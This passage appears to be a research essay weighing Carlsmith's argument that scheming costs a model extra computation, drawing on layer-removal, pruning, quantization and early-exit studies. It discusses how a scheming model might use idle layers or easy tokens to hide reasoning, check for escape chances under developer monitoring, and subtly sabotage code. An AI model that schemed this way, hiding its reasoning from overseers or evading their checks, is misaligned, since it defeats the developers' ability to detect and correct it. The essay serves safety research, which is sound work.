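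To estimate how much computation the decision alone takes, Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that can do up to 10,000 steps in a row for each input. The decision takes ten steps, and the network starts working towards reward only after finishing them. Scheming then uses about 0.1% of the computation that could have gone towards reward. Carlsmith, who credits this kind of argument to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, calls the calculation "very initial and hazy".

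The result depends heavily on how many layers each step needs. Ten steps would take up 1.25% of an 80-layer network such as Llama 3.1 70B if each layer could do ten steps, as in Carlsmith's network. If each step needed a whole layer, they would take up 12.5%. If each needed eight layers, as in the earlier example of a silent calculation, they would take up the entire forward pass.

According to the formula Liu and colleagues fitted to the Chinchilla data, losing 0.1% of a network's depth would raise the part of its prediction error that depends on depth by about 0.12%, which could easily go unnoticed. Losing ten layers out of 80 would raise it by about 17%. A present-day model could therefore hardly repeat a long chain of reasoning at every token without predicting noticeably worse, if the reasoning took layers away from the task.

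Carlsmith notes that a model might reason about scheming in parallel with its task, a point he credits to Ryan Greenblatt. It might also remember its decision instead of making it again in every forward pass, a point he credits to Evan Hubinger. If an 80-layer model used ten layers for this reasoning once in a 1,000-token answer, and later tokens could read the result, the reasoning would take up 10 of the 80,000 layer runs, or 0.0125%.

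A memory that lasts beyond one answer helps a scheming model less. If the weights store the conclusion "do well in training", gradient descent, which adjusts the weights, could reinforce that conclusion directly and discard the goals that led to it.

Carlsmith mainly compares the speed disadvantage of scheming with a simplicity advantage that schemers may have. Because so many different goals would lead a model to scheme, training could pick one that is simple to represent. He estimates that this would save at most 0.0001% of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model, and perhaps as few as 50 parameters. The 0.1% speed disadvantage is a thousand times larger, so he thinks it probably outweighs the simplicity advantage. Spare computation would have to remove 99.9% of the speed disadvantage to make the two percentages equal, but a percentage of computation may not matter as much as the same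 percentage of parameters.

### Small costs and training slack

Even a real cost of scheming matters only if training responds to it. In *On "slack" in training*, a section of the same report, Carlsmith uses "slack" to mean how weakly training pushes a model towards the highest possible reward. He compares low slack to a financial firm that fires anyone who falls behind, and high slack to a firm where employees can drink martinis at lunch as long as they sometimes make a profit.

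Spare computation at a token and slack in training weaken the speed argument in different ways. If a token has spare computation that the model can use, extra reasoning there may not lower reward at all. If training has slack, the reasoning may lower reward a little without training changing the model in response. Carlsmith suspects that pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, has less slack than the reinforcement learning that follows. He also thinks that developers could reduce the slack by training for longer and on more data. But he acknowledges that a difference of 0.1% could be too small to matter next to other influences, such as how much room a model gets for written reasoning or when its developers stop training.

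According to Carlsmith, the people most worried about schemers tend to expect scheming to take little extra effort. They think a sophisticated model would easily see that good performance protects its goals and easily tell a real opportunity from a trap. Carlsmith finds this plausible for the decision to do well in training, but less so for the search for opportunities. Developers may monitor the model closely and set traps for it, so he compares it to someone planning a coup in a surveillance state where the police control much of the available information. Too much checking will make a schemer worse at its task, but too little may get it caught or make it miss its chance.

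### The case that spare computation removes the cost

Carlsmith's estimate assumes that the ten steps delay useful work. Someone who doubts the speed argument can reply that most tokens need much less computation than the model has available. Small models can reproduce more than 90% of the tokens in some worked solutions, and trained readouts can often recover an acceptable token halfway through a network. If the remaining layers are not needed for those tokens, a schemer could use them to think about its situation. Its answers would be just as good, so training would not favor an honest model over it.

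A scheming model doesn't need to reason about its strategy at every token. A long answer contains hundreds of easy tokens, and the spare computation at one of them may be enough to settle on a strategy that the model can look up at later tokens. Scheming also doesn't require much computation in total. If even 1% of a forward pass were unused on average, that would be ten times what Carlsmith estimates scheming needs.

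This reply depends on a model being able to save idle computation at one token and use it anywhere else. The experiments in earlier sections give several reasons to doubt that it can.

### Easy tokens and decisive tokens

Reward often depends on a few tokens, and those tokens are the least likely to have computation to spare. Shrestha and colleagues removed one layer at a time and found that some layers made little difference, including early ones in Qwen and some deeper ones in Llama. Removing others caused sharp drops in mathematics or programming, while summaries stayed largely stable. The positions of these important layers varied with the model and the task. A layer that contributes little when a model summarises an article may therefore be essential when it adds two numbers. A schemer that used the same layers for its own reasoning at every token would then lose reward on the addition.

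A scheming model could avoid this by reasoning only at easy tokens, if it had an early sign of which tokens are easy, like DSpark's confidence scores. It would still have to read the stored conclusion at the decisive tokens, but reading a conclusion such as "do well here" should take much less computation than working it out.

A model can use the spare computation on easy tokens to decide to do well in training, because it can make that decision early and use it for the rest of the answer. Checking for opportunities can usually wait for an easy token too. But to sabotage a program with a subtle flaw, the model has to choose the wrong token at a point that matters and keep the surrounding code convincing, so the extra reasoning falls where the task is already hardest. Sabotage that makes the answer worse by the developers' measure also lowers reward directly, which spare computation can't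 offset.

### When extra reasoning lowers reward

A standard forward pass uses the same amount of computation whatever its layers compute. Ordinary training scores only the output, so the argument from spare computation is right that extra reasoning lowers reward only if it displaces or disturbs useful work. Carlsmith allows that gradient descent might favour faster reasoning even where speed brings no reward. If so, spare computation wouldn't remove the whole disadvantage of scheming, but he offers no evidence that gradient descent does this.

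Some training does limit or penalize computation. LongCat-Flash's router holds the average number of working experts to a target, so using experts for one purpose leaves fewer for others. A penalty on long answers has a similar effect on written reasoning. Carlsmith suggests that developers could put models under more time pressure or limit their computation so that the extra computation needed for scheming becomes a greater disadvantage, although this might also make the models less capable.

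Even if a model has spare computation for extra reasoning, training doesn't necessarily preserve that reasoning. Developers commonly use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each update unless the training signal pushes them back. A schemer performs well because it decides to, so reward would help preserve the weights behind that decision. Checking for a chance to escape brings no reward as long as the model never finds one, so weight decay might slowly erode the weights used for checking unless the model also used them for something else. Nobody seems to have tested this conjecture on a scheming model.

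### Twenty idle layers

Idle layers near the end of a network are also badly placed for planning. Suppose an 80-layer model writes 1,000 tokens, of which 700 settle by layer 60 and gain nothing from the last 20 layers. The whole text takes 80,000 layer-steps, where a layer-step is one layer run on one token. Of these, 700 × 20 = 14,000, or 17.5%, look spare, while Carlsmith's 0.1% would be only 80.

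To be useful for scheming, though, a result has to change what the model does. The token at which the model computes it has already settled, so the result has to reach a later token, where only higher layers can read it. The table shows how the total shrinks under stricter assumptions. Its last column gives the longest calculation that fits into the spare layers, however many tokens it is spread over.

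| Assumption | Usable layer-steps | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|
| All the spare layers are usable | 14,000 | 20 layers |
| Later tokens need the last 10 layers to act on a result | 7,000 | 10 layers |
| Later tokens read nothing from earlier ones above layer 65 | 2,800 | 4 layers |
| Later tokens read nothing from earlier ones above layer 60 | 0 | None |

In Llama 3.1 70B, later tokens hardly depended on most layers in the second half of the model, which suggests that the lower rows of the table apply. But this reflects what the model had learned to do, and a different training signal might teach it to pass more information through its late layers.

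The total is ample even in the third row, where 2,800 layer-steps is 35 times Carlsmith's 80. But the number of spare layers limits how many reasoning steps can run in sequence. If each step takes eight layers, even 20 spare layers have room for only two steps, however many easy tokens there are.

A schemer could do better by reasoning in the lower layers, alongside the task. Early exit and layer removal provide little evidence about this, because they identify layers that a token doesn't need, and a needed layer may still have room for a second calculation. The best evidence for such room comes from tests in which models counted letters and did another task with little loss, or worked out a small sum while copying a sentence. Those tests involved modest calculations and easy text.

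### Reasoning in writing

A model that reasons in writing before it answers can avoid the limit on depth. An aside of 30 tokens about the model's long-term plans would make up 0.5% of a 6,000-token solution. If training rewards only the final answer, the aside does not lower the reward unless it distracts the model or uses up a limited allowance of tokens.

*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* discusses DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning with no pressure to make its reasoning look harmless. The author guesses that the extra time scheming takes doesn't matter for such models, because their training has plenty of slack and explores alternatives poorly. To test this, the author proposes starting a model with a short scheming passage at the beginning of its reasoning, then giving it as much reinforcement learning as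 R1-Zero had. The author predicts with 75% confidence that this training would not remove the passage, even with a mild penalty on length.

The same post nevertheless lowers its estimate of the probability of scheming in the first AI systems that could speed up alignment research tenfold, from about 25% to 15%. Its reasons are unrelated to speed. Most of the information in a model comes from human text, which rarely describes helpful assistants who are secretly plotting. Reinforcement learning adds comparatively little, and most of that concerns how to solve problems. The model also uses the same weights for short answers and long reasoning, so training it to behave well in one should carry over to the other.

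One commenter objected that an OpenAI model reasoned at great length about how its developers would grade it, and did so more as training went on. The author replied that these examples came from environments whose prompts point towards scheming, and limited the claim to regular training environments. The commenter's own explanation for why DeepSeek's model doesn't scheme was that it has no hidden goals and doesn't operate over long enough periods.

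Developers can read a schemer's written reasoning, and Carlsmith lists making models plan in readable text among the ways to put schemers at a greater disadvantage. Spare computation inside the network matters most for a schemer that keeps its reasoning out of the text, but the network's depth limits that hidden reasoning.

### A weaker objection is not evidence of scheming

The speed argument is a reason to expect less scheming, so spare computation can at most remove that reason. Suppose, for illustration, that someone puts the chance of scheming at 25% after cutting the odds by a third because of the speed argument. If they gave up the argument entirely, their estimate would rise to 33%. If they had already thought that training slack makes the extra computation for scheming irrelevant, their estimate would not change.

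Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than people. His main reason for concern is that a very wide range of goals would lead such a model to perform well in training in order to gain power. Idle layers do not give a model any of those goals. We would expect to find them in honest models as much as in schemers, so finding them does not help distinguish the two.

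Another reason to doubt that models will scheme would apply even if computation were unlimited. Carlsmith suggests that a model whose habits and preferences are directed at its task may perform better than one that works only for a distant payoff, just as someone who loves laying bricks may lay them better than someone who does it for the money. He calls this speculative and gives it little weight.

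### Do longer-trained models have less to spare?

Almost all the evidence on spare computation comes from open models. The largest models in the layer-skipping tests had 405 billion parameters, but the layer-removal experiments stopped at 70 billion and the compression studies below at 32 billion. We therefore have to extrapolate to closed frontier models, and the trends are mixed. In the early-exit tests by Wei and colleagues, the room for exiting early mostly shrank in newer generations but mostly grew with model size.

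Compression offers another way to look for trends. If long training fills a network with useful work, damaging a long-trained network should do more harm. Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, fitted a simple formula to ten models with 1.3 to 30 billion parameters:

score after pruning = original score · P₀ · (1 − r)^α

Here r is the share of the model removed, α determines how fast the score falls, and P₀ corrects for offsets at low r. On average, removing half of a model leaves 82% of its score on multiple-choice reasoning tests but only 27% on CoQA, a conversational question-answering test. The reasoning figure may be too high, since multiple-choice tests also hid much of the damage from layer removal.

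The older LLaMA-13B and OPT-30B stayed competitive with 30 to 40% removed, while the newer and smaller LLaMA-3.2-3B and Phi-3-mini got sharply worse before 20% was removed. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that compact, highly optimised models have less redundant capacity. But the models differ in size and age, so either could explain the result.

*CAST* (2025) compares models of more similar size. In one experiment, a method called Wanda set two of every four neighbouring weights to zero without retraining. The table shows average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests, first with Wanda and then with the paper's own method, which retrains the model on 7.5 billion tokens while choosing which weights to remove.

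| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Intact | Pruned, no retraining | Pruned with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 154 | 59.6% | 50.6% | 58.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 286 | 57.2% | 46.0% | 55.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1,875 | 59.7% | 42.5% | 58.4% |

The models with more training per parameter lost more accuracy without retraining. Perplexity on Wikipedia text followed the same order. It roughly doubled in the two Llama 2 models and quadrupled in Llama 3 8B. This supports the idea that long training uses up slack, though Llama 3 also differs from Llama 2 in its data and vocabulary.

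Retraining makes this evidence less clear. After 40 billion tokens, the pruned Llama 3 8B scored 59.4% on these tests, almost the same as the intact model, although it scored about 3 points lower on MMLU and 6 points lower on a test of factual trivia. So even a model trained on 15 trillion tokens had weights that could be removed with fairly little loss, if it was then retrained.

### Damage from rounding and skipping

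The evidence from quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, is different. Kumar et al. (2024) and Ouyang et al. (2024) concluded that quantization harms models more when they have been trained on more data. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) dispute this in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*. They followed open models with up to 32 billion parameters through up to 15 trillion tokens of training.

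In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the error from 4-bit storage rose early in training and then stayed nearly level for trillions of tokens. It jumped only when the developers lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues then trained small models on different amounts of data, up to 100 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate at the end of each run. The final errors were similar regardless of the amount of data. The earlier studies had tied the learning rate schedule to the length of training, which probably made it look as if training on more data increased the error.

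They suggest this happens because a low learning rate lets the weights settle where small changes do more harm. If so, rounding error would reflect how finely training has tuned the weights and be a poor measure of how much of the network is idle.

Experiments that skip layers are more relevant. Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, skipped one layer at a time at several stages of training and measured how often the model's top prediction changed. They tested five models on up to three kinds of text, for a total of 11 combinations. Between the first and last stages, the average effect grew in eight combinations and shrank in the three that involved OLMo-2 7B. On general text, skipping a layer changed an average of 14.6% of that model's predictions at the first stage and 13.1% at the last.

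Tao and colleagues also looked for the cause of the growing effect of skipping a layer in the small model Pythia-160M. During training, the skipped layer's contribution grew by half relative to the residual stream, while the effect on the output of disturbances of equal relative size fell slightly. Skipping a layer therefore mattered more because the layers contributed more, not because the rest of the network had become more fragile. Longer training left less idle depth in this model, but the result for OLMo-2 7B shows that this is not a general rule.

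### Larger models and the incentive to remove waste

Model size doesn't settle the question either. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that going from 8-bit to 4-bit weights lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B only from 73.1% to 72.7%, while the version with half a billion parameters fell from 21.3% to 12.8%. *Train Large, Then Compress* (2020) found that larger versions of RoBERTa, an early language model, also lost less accuracy from 4-bit storage, and that the length of pre-training made hardly any difference.

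However, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found that larger models repaired less of the same amount of damage. They tested six Pythia models on sentences with two names, where the model has to supply the name that appears only once. They switched off the attention heads that retrieve this name until its direct support had fallen by 0.5 on the scale of the model's raw scores. In the 410-million-parameter model, the rest of the network made up for the whole loss. In the 12-billion-parameter model, 0.38 of the 0.5 reached the output, but the correct name kept most of its original lead of about 4.3.

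All six models were trained on the same number of tokens, so the larger ones had less training per parameter. If training per parameter alone determined how well a model tolerates damage, the larger models should have tolerated it better. Some of the small model's recovery also came from attention heads that normally suppress the right answer and suppressed it less after the damage. A network can therefore tolerate damage because its parts compensate for one another, even if none of them was idle. This test covers one narrow skill, but it shows why a compression score doesn't directly measure spare computation.

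DeepMind's Chinchilla research recommended about 20 training tokens per parameter to get the best model for a given training budget. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) notes that developers routinely train small models on more than this because smaller models cost less to run. The totals it lists work out to about 860 tokens per parameter for Google's Gemma-7B and about 890 for Gemma 2-9B. If developers of closed models do the same, those models' weights may have less spare capacity than those of the older open models in many of these experiments.

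According to Carlsmith, Hubinger expects scale to help schemers because larger models have more computation available, so training can increasingly favour simple methods over fast ones. Longer training and larger models could therefore have opposite effects on how much a schemer's extra computation counts against it. Companies do not publish enough about their models for outsiders to tell which effect is larger.

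A developer would find it hard to remove all the wasted computation from a network of fixed depth, because the network has to be deep enough for the hardest tokens it is meant to handle, and every easy token passes through the same layers.
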